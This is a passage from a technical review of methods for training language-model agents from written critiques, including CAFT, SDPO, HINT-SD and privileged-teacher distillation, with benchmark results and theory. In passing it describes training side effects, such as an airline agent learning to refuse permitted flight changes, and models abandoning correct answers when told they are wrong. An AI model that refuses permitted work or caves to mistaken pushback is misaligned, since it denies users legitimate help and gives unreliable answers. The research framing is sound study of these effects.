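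In one condition, Gemma 4 31B was both expert and student, which tests whether a model can learn from its own critiques. It improved by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 on WebShop. Because it had the answers at hand when it wrote the critiques, this is only weak evidence about models that have to judge their work unaided. After a second round of training, on new runs from the improved model, its customer-service score fell from 69.4% to 65.4%, almost back to where it started. A second round did help the two small Gemma models in customer service, and it helped all four students on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average.

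### Comparison with copying the expert

If a better model is available, an alternative is to train the student on that expert's successful runs. On WebShop, this left the three smaller students with scores between 15.0% and 19.1%, lower than before any training. They had learned to search like the expert but not when to stop, and kept looking at products until they ran out of turns.

In customer service, copying worked well for two of the three students.

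| Student | Expert's runs | CAFT | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3 | 60.3 | 56.0 |

Expert critiques are therefore not always more useful for training than whole expert runs. Whole runs can show a student how to handle situations it never reached by itself, and the mixed results for the Gemma models suggest that students learn partly different things from the two kinds of data.

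Zeng and colleagues then tested each kind of training as preparation for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method GEPA was compared with earlier. They ran 300 steps with Nemotron on the customer-service tasks. Starting from the CAFT model led to scores about 5 points higher on new tasks than starting from either the original model or the one trained on the expert's runs. It also took only about 60 steps from the CAFT model to match the best result reached from the original model. The model trained on the expert's runs earned higher rewards than the original during training, but did no better on new tasks. The researchers think it had memorised patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. They tried this with only one student and one set of tasks.

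### Other explanations for the gain

Adding a critique to a correction makes the target longer. Because the loss is summed over tokens, the longer target gives wrong turns more influence relative to correct ones, and the experiments with the weight show that changing this balance alone can move the score by several points. A comparison with targets of equal length, like the one for mathematics, would help separate the effect of the critique's content from the effect of its length. The problem is probably worst on WebShop, where a corrected action may be only a click on "Next" but a critique is a full sentence.

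WebShop agents are also told to reason before each action, but the expert's correction contains only the action. Training on such corrections might teach the agent to skip its reasoning. A critique would hide some of that damage by putting text back before the action, which could partly explain why Nemotron scored 17.7 points higher with critiques than with corrections on this test.

The critiques don't always separate the fault from the remedy. "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" describes a fault, but a reader can infer the right action from it. Critiques may work better than corrections partly because they state the remedy in a more general form.

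All the critiques came from one expert, Gemma 4 31B, and three of the four students belong to its model family. In customer service, Gemma 4 31B also played the customer and judged whether the agent had given the required information, so students trained on its writing may have learned to deal with this particular customer. Other experts could give smaller gains, as GPT-4o-mini did in mathematics.

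The test tasks were new, but they came from the same airline, retailer and online shop as the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues did not measure how the students behaved elsewhere, or whether individual corrections spread to cases where they did not apply. For example, an airline agent could learn to check the fare before every flight change but also start refusing cabin upgrades. If flight changes were more common in the test, its success rate would still go up.

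## Training a model to match its own critique-informed behaviour

Fine-tuning methods such as CAFT give the model a text to copy, so the critic's mistakes can become training targets. Other methods use the critique only to find out how the model itself would have acted if it had known about the mistake, then train it to act that way without the critique.

### From a critique to a training signal

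The basic method has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task without a critique. In this role it is the student.
2. A critic reads the run and writes a critique.
3. A copy of the model receives the critique along with everything the student saw. This copy is the critique-informed teacher. It writes no new attempt. It goes through the student's own text and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next token is.
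4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher has the same or nearly the same weights as the student, and differs only in having privileged information. Scoring an existing text is much faster than generating a new one.

The loss compares the two sets of probabilities at every position t:

L = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the task and the conversation so far, y is the student's text and c is the critique. The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

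KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) ÷ q(v) )

The sum is over all possible next tokens v, and it is zero when the distributions agree. The training algorithm holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the teacher to ignore the critique.

Take step 4 of the airline run, and suppose for simplicity that each possible action is a single token. The critique is "You did not check whether the fare allows changes."

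| Next action | Student | Teacher | log(teacher ÷ student) | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the booking | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | 0.61 |
| Look up the fare rule | 0.15 | 0.85 | +1.73 | 0.32 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The divergence is 0.80 × 2.08 − 0.15 × 1.73 = 1.40 nats. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 on the student's raw scores for the three options. The third option's probability rises slightly at first because the booking call loses so much, but further updates bring it back to 0.05.

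A bare rejection would also make the booking call less likely, but it would leave the student's preference for the fare lookup over the other options unchanged, and it would penalise the sensible steps in the same run. If the teacher understands the critique, it should agree with the student wherever the critique gives no reason to act differently, so training should leave those steps almost unchanged. A false critique misleads the teacher and then the student, so the method is no more accurate than the critic.

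### Credit for every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used this loss in a method called SDPO, which they released in January. They show that its gradient has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a different measure of credit. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each task and gives every token of an attempt the same credit:

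A = reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group

SDPO gives each possible next token v its own credit:

Aₜ(v) = log( p(v | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ÷ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

These are the values in the fourth column of the table above. If every attempt in the group fails, GRPO assigns zero credit throughout, so the model learns nothing from that task. With SDPO, the model can still learn from the feedback.

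The main test used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback was the output of failed tests, such as a "division by zero" error with the line number and the input that caused it. When another attempt in the group had passed, the teacher also received that program. Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

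SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and assigns credit more finely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's credit over all the tokens of an answer, so that each answer got a single number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the information in the feedback helps even when the algorithm cannot direct it at particular tokens.

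Only part of that information described the fault. In a shorter comparison, students reached 39.9% when the teacher was given only the test output, 42.6% when it was given only a successful program, and 48.3% when it was given both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's context lowered the result to 44.5%. Before training, the teacher's own answers produced the same test output as the student's 30% of the time when its context included the failed attempt, compared with 10% when it didn't. This resembles the copying that Gumaan measured in small agents.

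SDPO also requires a model that can use feedback in its context. It beat GRPO only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues took nine very hard problems one at a time, letting the model attempt each repeatedly and updating its weights after each batch of attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, this found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the context. On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the teacher's initial success rate was zero.

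Other groups have had less success with SDPO. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and it averaged 38.8% across eight tests with SDPO and 39.6% with GRPO. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B as an agent with feedback from its tools. They found that SDPO trailed GRPO by about 2 points on τ-bench's retail tasks and 7 on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps. Each group used its own implementation, but these results suggest that raw feedback from the environment often gives the teacher too little information.

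### Learning from a second attempt

The teacher can also write a new attempt for the student to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method of this kind. A model answers a question, a judge writes a critique, and the model answers again with the critique in its context. Training then makes the model more likely to give successful second answers when it sees only the question.

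An alternative is to reward the model for both attempts in the conversation, but on two of three kinds of logic puzzle, this left first attempts no better than ordinary GRPO did. The model could earn the reward by learning to use critiques, which it won't have after deployment.

Training on second attempts has a problem of its own, which gets worse as the critiques get better. Suppose the algorithm compares each second attempt with the average of its group, as GRPO does. If all N second attempts succeed, or all fail, each one equals the average and the update is zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

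pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

With 8 attempts per group and a 90% success rate, the probability that all attempts succeed or all fail is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the model learns nothing from 43% of groups. At a 99% success rate, this rises to 92%. The student may still be failing most of its first attempts, and could learn a great deal from these answers.

Song and colleagues solve this by comparing second attempts with the average of the first attempts. If 2 of 8 first attempts were correct, that average is 0.25. A successful second attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, even if the other seven also succeed, and a failed one gets −0.25. Once the critiques are reliable, the updates disappear only when the first attempts are all correct too, at which point the model has nothing left to learn from that question. Li and colleagues instead use MulFeRL, which acts when a whole group fails and then succeeds after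 feedback. It pairs each success with one of the earlier failures and trains the model to prefer the success.

Song and colleagues' second method combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the judge's critique of its answer. Weston's question-answering networks learned from their teacher's replies in much the same way. The table shows first-attempt scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B.

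| Test | Before training | GRPO | Second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on puzzles, where the test questions closely resemble the training questions, and modest in mathematics. The larger judge may also have passed on some of its skill through the critiques. When the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct, training on second attempts worked much less well.

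Guo and colleagues train an agent to predict what each tool call will return and to match a teacher that has seen the actual result. This combination beat SDPO by 6.4 points on τ-bench's retail tasks and by 10.7 on AppWorld. It also beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6 points, respectively, although it used no rewards.

*Text2Grad* (2025) keeps rewards but attaches them to parts of the output. It maps each phrase of a critique to the span of text it describes and gives that span a positive or negative reward. In the airline run, "changed the flight without checking the fare" would map to the booking call, while "offered two suitable flights" would map to the message in step 3. Song and colleagues object that such methods turn the text back into numbers. A negative reward on the booking call makes that call less likely but carries no information about the fare lookup that should replace it.

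### Choosing the steps to train on

Scoring everything the student did causes a further problem in long runs. Suppose the teacher is given the airline critique and scores the whole run. In step 4, it favours the fare lookup over the booking call. It then scores the student's original step 5, which confirms the change, although an agent that had looked up the fare wouldn't have written that message. The teacher's probabilities for step 5 therefore describe how to continue after a mistake that a corrected agent wouldn't have made, and the student is updated on every token of that step.

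Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, deal with this by training only on selected steps. Their method, from May, works as follows:

1. The agent makes four attempts at each task.
2. After a failed attempt, a copy of the agent reads the entire run and names up to three faulty steps, with a correction of one or two sentences for each.
3. For each of these steps, the teacher sees the history up to that point plus the correction. The student sees only the history.
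4. The loss covers only the tokens of the selected steps.

If I is the set of selected steps, hᵢ the history before step i, fᵢ the correction and aᵢ the action that the student took, the loss is

L = Σ over i in I, Σₜ KL( p(· | hᵢ, aᵢ,₁ … aᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | hᵢ, fᵢ, aᵢ,₁ … aᵢ,ₜ₋₁) )

In the airline run, the set *I* would contain only step 4, and the loss would leave out the closing message. In a real AppWorld example, the agent had to start a Spotify playlist long enough for a workout. The critic flagged a search at turn 14 that lacked the access token and a search at turn 15 that used a variable the agent had never defined. For turn 15, it recommended using the earlier login result.

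The researchers tested the method on AppWorld and on BFCL v3, a test of multi-turn tool use. The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.94% | 5.98% |
| Fine-tuning on runs by GPT-5.4-mini | 28.44% | 6.82% |
| GRPO | 31.56% | 7.49% |
| Matching the teacher on the whole run | 30.78% | 9.74% |
| Feedback on every turn (OpenClaw-RL) | 28.28% | 7.65% |
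| HINT-SD, first faulty step only | 36.25% | 16.54% |
| HINT-SD, up to three faulty steps | 41.88% | 18.46% |

HINT-SD, which trains only on selected steps, beat whole-run training by 11.1 points on BFCL v3 and 8.7 on AppWorld. It also took less than half as long per training step as giving feedback on every turn. The whole-run version is the researchers' own adaptation of SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues designed for single answers. This adaptation places one critique of the entire run before the task, while HINT-SD places separate corrections at the faulty steps. The 11.1-point gain therefore reflects more specific feedback, better placement and a narrower loss combined.

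In a separate test that involved no training, Yeo and colleagues isolated the effect of where a correction is placed. They had the critic write one correction for each failed run, then gave the agent that correction either at the start of a new run or just before the faulty step, after replaying the earlier steps. They compared each of these runs with one from the same starting point without feedback.

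| Gain in success rate | At the start | At the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | +2.68 points | +8.67 points |
| AppWorld | +0.44 points | +2.16 points |

The same critique was three to five times as useful when given at the step it described. This matters for training because a teacher that acts on the correction gives the student a better target.

The written corrections account for only part of the gain in the main table. When the researchers used the environment's own output as feedback instead, the agent still scored 36.25% on BFCL v3 and 15.90% on AppWorld. Written corrections added 5.6 and 2.6 points, about a third of the total gain over the untrained agent on BFCL v3 and a fifth on AppWorld. Corrections by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger critic, raised the scores to 48.59% and 20.81%.

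The method depends on choosing the right turns. In 631 failed BFCL v3 runs, the critic selected 765 turns, and GPT-5.4-mini judged 90.7% of them relevant to the failure. The remaining 9.3% amount to about 71 turns, or one misdirected update for every nine failed runs. GPT-5.4-mini also identified the faulty turns independently. Its choices matched 85.4% of the relevant turns where a tool call had visibly failed, but only 57.4% of those where the agent had reasoned badly or lost track of the situation. A stricter count that adds these mismatches to the 71 gives about 242 turns, or 32% of the total. Many of the mismatches were off by only one turn, and allowing for that lowers the count to about 141.

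These rates are still far better than the 24% to 46% that specialised methods achieved on Who&When and LongRCA Bench. BFCL v3 is easier in this respect, since 58% of the selected turns had an explicit execution failure visible to the critic in the tool's response. The airline's booking tool accepted the forbidden change without an error, so the mistake in step 4 is the harder kind. The reference labels also came from a model, not from people.

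### A single hint in a production run

In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described training a commercial coding agent with local feedback. A single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

The developers insert a short hint into the context just before the faulty turn, in this case a reminder listing the available tools. The hint makes the nonexistent tool less probable and the valid ones more probable. A KL loss, applied only to that turn, trains the agent towards these new probabilities when the hint is absent, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole run. The company used the technique on several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the agent communicates with users.

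Cursor's use of the method to train Composer 2.5 shows that it is practical at commercial scale. But Cursor published no comparison with a version trained without the hints, so we can't tell how well the method works. Composer 2.5 also had 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as its predecessor, which could also explain its better scores.

### When the teacher misses the mistake

All these methods assume that privileged information changes the teacher's probabilities at the right place. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this assumption on wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. Model graders marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers then compared the shift in the teacher's probabilities just after the first such sentence with the shifts after sound sentences in the same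 solution. They also checked whether the teacher made the student's next words less likely at that point, as a useful correction should.

The table shows the range over three problem sets for Qwen3-1.7B, which was both student and teacher. The unit is the standard deviation of the shifts after sound sentences.

| What the teacher sees | Extra shift at the error | Change in the student's next words |
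|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |

With the correct solution in its context, the teacher reacted no more to errors than to sound reasoning. The critics had the same solution, so the difference comes from how they used it. Finding an error requires comparing two arguments line by line, which a model that only scores the next token never does. A critic makes that comparison in advance and gives the teacher the result.

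Each critique quoted the faulty sentence (the location) and explained why it was wrong (the fault). Maniparambil and colleagues removed each part in turn and found that the quotation determined where the teacher reacted, while the reason determined whether it reacted usefully. On the logic puzzles, the change in the student's next words was −0.62 with the full critique, −0.47 with only the reason and −0.16 with only the quotation. With a larger teacher, the quotation alone backfired, making the student's words slightly more likely.

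Training results are less one-sided. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. It solved 50.9% after GRPO. Adding a teacher raised this by 5.5 points when the teacher had critiques and by 5.8 when it had the correct solution. Using both brought it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques. A teacher can evidently be useful even if it doesn't react differently at the errors. The experiment was small, at 100 training steps.

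An error message can also direct the teacher to the wrong part of a step. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail agent that invented a customer's name and looked it up, when it should have asked the customer. The tool returned only "user not found". A teacher shown this message diverged from the student mainly on the invented name, while a teacher shown a written diagnosis diverged on the choice of tool. Across all turns where the agent had used the wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the divergence between student and teacher when the teacher saw only tool output, and for 37.6% when it saw a diagnosis.

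A clear critique doesn't help if the teacher can't apply it. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody trains the teacher to read critiques, so its guidance stops improving while the student catches up. Their method alternates between training the teacher to tell successful attempts from failed ones with the critique in view and training the student to match the teacher. This beat SDPO and GRPO on science questions and programming. Plain reinforcement learning on rewards remained better on hard mathematics and with base models without instruction tuning.

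A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the student. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) filters critiques from a weaker model, then applies the same loss to them.

### When the teacher knows too much

The opposite danger is that the teacher acts on information the student could not have had. Suppose the teacher in the airline example sees the official outcome, "refuse the change". It may then favour a refusal in step 1, before the agent has opened the reservation. A student trained to match the teacher would learn to refuse flight changes without checking the fare, even when the customer's ticket allows them.

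Liu and colleagues found this kind of harm in customer-service agents. They trained Qwen3-4B on τ-bench's retail tasks, and separately on WebShop, with teachers given different information. They used τ-bench's airline tasks only for testing.

| What the teacher sees | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained agent) | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| A complete successful run | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
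| The tool's output for that turn | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| The tool's output, the outcome and a diagnosis of that turn | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| (GRPO, no teacher) | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |

The complete run gave the teacher the most information, but it was the only context that made the agent worse than before training. The researchers attribute this to the teacher judging each action by whether it matched the successful run, even where the student's conversation had taken a different course. Their method, HINT (unrelated to HINT-SD), gives the teacher a short diagnosis for each turn and no later actions to copy. When the teacher had only the diagnosis, without the tool's output or the outcome, the agent already reached 33.9% on the retail tasks.

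The agent wrote these diagnoses itself, and one of the researchers checked 75 of them and found about a third wrong or useless. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the agent on the corrected actions in the same diagnoses, it reached only 29.1%. A bad correction does less damage when it only influences a teacher than when the agent is trained to copy it.

The final answer is the riskiest thing to show a teacher, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods. A teacher that has seen the answer stops expressing doubt, and a student trained to match it may stop checking its work. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) explains how leaks of hidden information can grow. Student and teacher share their weights, so an update that trains the student to anticipate the hidden information also makes the teacher rely on it more. The next update then leaks more of it, until training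 collapses. *DemoPSD* (2026) counters this by weakening the loss at the positions that leak most. Zeng and colleagues told their WebShop expert to cite only reasons that the agent could find on its screen, and that rule should reduce leaks here too.

Selecting steps doesn't fully solve the problem of later tokens either. Once the student has written the name of the booking tool in step 4, the teacher must score the arguments of a call that it would not have made. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes CriticOPD, in which the student discards the text that follows an error and rewrites it with the critique in its context.

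## Experiments comparing named faults with bare rejections

Most comparisons between critiques and rewards change several things at once, including the one between SDPO and GRPO. To isolate the effect of naming the fault, an experiment has to keep the model, the tasks and the number of attempts the same and change only the content of the feedback. The closest tests use mathematics problems and short text questions rather than agent tasks.

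### The advantage that theory predicts

The count of 31, 7 and 1 possible causes in the airline run has a more general counterpart in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees the action's reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of the task that determines both the rewards and the feedback.

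Their guarantee requires three conditions:

- The set includes the true hypothesis, and the learner can work out which actions are good under each hypothesis.
- The learner can tell when a piece of feedback contradicts a hypothesis.
- On average, no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one does.

The airline count depended on much the same conditions.

The key quantity is the transfer eluder dimension. It measures how often the learner can still be unsure about the reward of a new action after feedback on earlier ones. Let ℓ(a, o, η) be 0 if feedback o on action a is consistent with hypothesis η, and positive otherwise. Let r_η(a) be the reward of a under η. A new action *a* is predictable from earlier actions a₁ … aₙ, with tolerance ε, if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses η and η′:

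if Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², then |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here η′ generates the feedback o, and ℓ_min is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on it. In words, if η explains the earlier feedback about as well as η′ does, the two must nearly agree on the reward of *a*. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action is predictable from the earlier ones.

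Xu and colleagues calculate it for a problem with L steps and S options at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column applies their formulas to five steps with ten options each. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates of the number of attempts.

| Feedback | Part of a critique | Dimension | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | verdict | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
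| Which step is the first wrong one | location | S × L | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | remedy | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | (a demonstration) | constant | 1 |

A learner that receives only a verdict may have to try every combination of steps. If the feedback also identifies the first wrong step, the learner can keep the earlier steps and search one step at a time. If the feedback includes the correction, the learner doesn't need to search.

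The table has no row for a fault without a remedy. "You did not check whether the fare allows changes" rules out some options at step 4 but may leave several, so it would fall between the location and the remedy.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from words is never harder than learning from rewards if the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that assign different rewards. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the most promising action. Its total loss over T attempts grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from a factor for the number of hypotheses and some smaller terms. A dimension 100 times smaller lowers this bound tenfold.

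Real models should gain much less than the table suggests, because they start with some skill. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time already completes about a third of its runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so it can learn from rewards in far fewer than 100,000 attempts. The dimension is also a poor guide in some easy cases. It can be infinite when feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the other rewards, even though the learner needs only one try. The theory covers only single actions with no lasting effect on the environment, whereas a forbidden booking changes what the airline agent can do next.

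### "Incorrect", with and without a critique

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested the verdict and the critique separately. Each question gives a scenario and a causal claim, and the model answers yes or no on whether the claim is valid. One claim is that the US government significantly increased alcohol-related deaths during Prohibition by having poison added to industrial alcohol. GPT-4 Turbo answered yes, but according to the benchmark, it overlooked that regions with stricter enforcement had both more poisoned alcohol and more desperate drinkers.

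In the main experiment, the models first answered 1,360 such questions. The researchers returned the wrong answers with either a follow-up question or a critique taken from the benchmark's explanation. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its wrong answers after the follow-up question and 90.5% after the critique. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 24.5% and 77.6%.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the critique because the two messages differed in verdict and tone as well as in content. The control message was "Are you sure this is correct?", which isn't a rejection, since someone might ask the same about a right answer. The other message said that the model had evaluated the claim incorrectly and presented the critique as coming from a "senior auditor".

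A later test used six messages to separate most of these differences. GPT-4o wrote some of the critiques after seeing the scenario and the model's reasoning, but not the right answer. The researchers sent each message after wrong answers to count how many the models corrected, and after about 49 correct answers to count how many they changed to wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave 170 of the wrong answers, and GPT-5.2 gave about 1,350.

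| Message | GPT-4 Turbo: repaired | GPT-4 Turbo: flipped | GPT-5.2: repaired | GPT-5.2: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect" | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect" and the benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| "Incorrect" and GPT-4o's critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o's critique, no verdict | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
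| GPT-4o's critique without causal terms, no verdict | 34.5% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |

When both messages include the verdict, the benefit of the benchmark's critique shrinks from 59 points to 7.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 53 to 8.1 for GPT-5.2. The benefit of GPT-4o's critique is 6.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.9 for GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of five answers that could be chance.

The two-answer format of the questions makes bare rejections more useful, because a model that accepts that its answer was incorrect can infer the right one without an explanation. An airline agent told that its run was wrong has many more alternatives to choose from, so critiques could help it more than they helped here.

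For GPT-4 Turbo, the verdict contributed more to repairs than the critique did. GPT-4o's critique without a verdict repaired about as many answers as "Are you sure?" did. The critique alone repaired 59.4% and 64.1% in two other runs of the same comparison, so its exact effect is uncertain. Every version that included "incorrect" repaired over 80%.

The GPT-5.2 figures need more caution. In February, GPT-5.2 got 3.7% of the questions wrong. In April, when the researchers ran the six-message test, it got about 99% wrong with the same prompt and scoring. They suspect that the provider had changed the model behind the interface. But 99% is far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that something in the test had also stopped working. That error rate would leave only about ten correct answers, so the 49 or so correct answers in the flip test presumably came from elsewhere.

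### What the false flips measure

In the flip tests, the model had answered correctly but was told its answer was incorrect. The flip rate therefore measures how much damage a mistaken rejection does. In the airline example, the equivalent would be rejecting a run in which the agent had properly changed a flexible ticket.

GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 15 of 49 correct answers when told only "incorrect", but just 3 when "incorrect" came with the benchmark's critique. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. GPT-5.2's drop from about 15 abandoned correct answers to 7 is less certain.

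However, this test unfairly favors the benchmark's critique, which explains why the right answer is right. When a model has already given that answer, the message contradicts itself, because the first sentence calls the answer wrong and the critique supports it. GPT-4o's critiques better indicate what a real critic would achieve, because GPT-4o wasn't given the answer. With its critiques, flips fell to 5 of 49 for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly fell for GPT-5.2.

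The flips matter more when the critic is wrong more often. Suppose a critic rejects 100 answers, 80 wrong and 20 right. At GPT-4 Turbo's rates, a bare rejection would repair about 65 answers and spoil 6, a net gain of 59. With GPT-4o's critique added, it would repair about 68 and spoil 2, a net gain of 66. Most of the extra gain comes from spoiling fewer answers.

Leaving out the verdict was safest, with no flips for either model, but GPT-4 Turbo then repaired far fewer mistakes. Chang and Geng recommend including the verdict only when the critic is very confident that the answer is wrong.

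### Whether the content of the critique matters

A critique might help merely because it is long and looks serious. To test this, Chang and Geng used a larger version of the benchmark to compare causal critiques with messages of the same length and structure that contained no causal terms.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo (782 wrong answers) | GPT-5.2 (369 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |
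| Structured message without causal terms | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| Causal critique | 58.7% | 69.9% |

Most of the gain came from receiving any structured message. The causal content added 5.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the general message, though that difference could be due to chance. In the six-message test, the causal content added 21.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo and about one point for GPT-5.2. A capable model may need only a prompt to look again in an organised way to find the fault itself. Xu and Wu found much the same with tool errors that agents could see in their own calls.

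A critique's tone can undo its benefit. Chang and Geng compared authoritative critiques with polite ones on 1,000 questions per model. With the authoritative tone, GPT-3.5 ended with 16 fewer correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 7 fewer. Both models changed more correct answers to wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 fixed no more of its wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the authoritative tone, and GPT-4o's total didn't change. These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't test whether a critique works better than a bare rejection. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the critique, fixing 10 of 12 wrong answers compared with all 12 after "Are you sure?", but 12 cases are too few to conclude anything.

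### A limit on rewards for outcomes

Chang and Geng also prove a theorem about learning from outcomes alone. Suppose that a hidden cause C affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. The two rise together, so

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)

A learner whose reward depends only on X and Y has no reason to drop the false belief that X causes Y, because that belief predicts the outcomes just as well as the truth. A learner that can set X itself and records the results will find that

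P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y)

where do(X) means that someone fixed X from outside, such as by giving away ice cream in January. With enough such experiments, and some technical assumptions, the learner rejects the false cause.

In a simulation of 500 rounds, the reward-only learner became 99% confident in the false cause. The confidence of the learner with experimental records in that cause fell to 1% within about 50 rounds. Its total loss was 8.8, compared with 349.2 for the reward-only learner.

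The theorem supports the complaint that a reward can reinforce a right answer reached for a wrong reason, but it doesn't show that words themselves help. The second learner does better because it has experimental data, and a table of numbers would carry the same information. A critic that had seen only X and Y could write a fluent critique and still name the wrong cause.

### Problems the model had always failed

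On a yes-or-no question, a critique can add little to the word "incorrect". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, used mathematics problems, where "incorrect" rules out only one of countless answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until its scores stopped rising. The trained model still failed all four attempts on 29% of the training problems. The researchers then gave it one of three messages and asked it to revise its failed answers.

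| Message | Revisions that were correct | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, and the right answer is given | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

This is the largest advantage for critiques in any of these tests, well above the one in *Feedback Friction*.

In the second row, the model had the right answer and could have copied it, yet it did no better than after the plain rejection. This suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model barely used the short messages. The critiques ran to hundreds of words and worked through the solution step by step, so they may have contained much of a correct derivation. The model may also respond better to text that looks like the solutions it was trained to write. The 48-point gap therefore can't be attributed to naming the fault alone.

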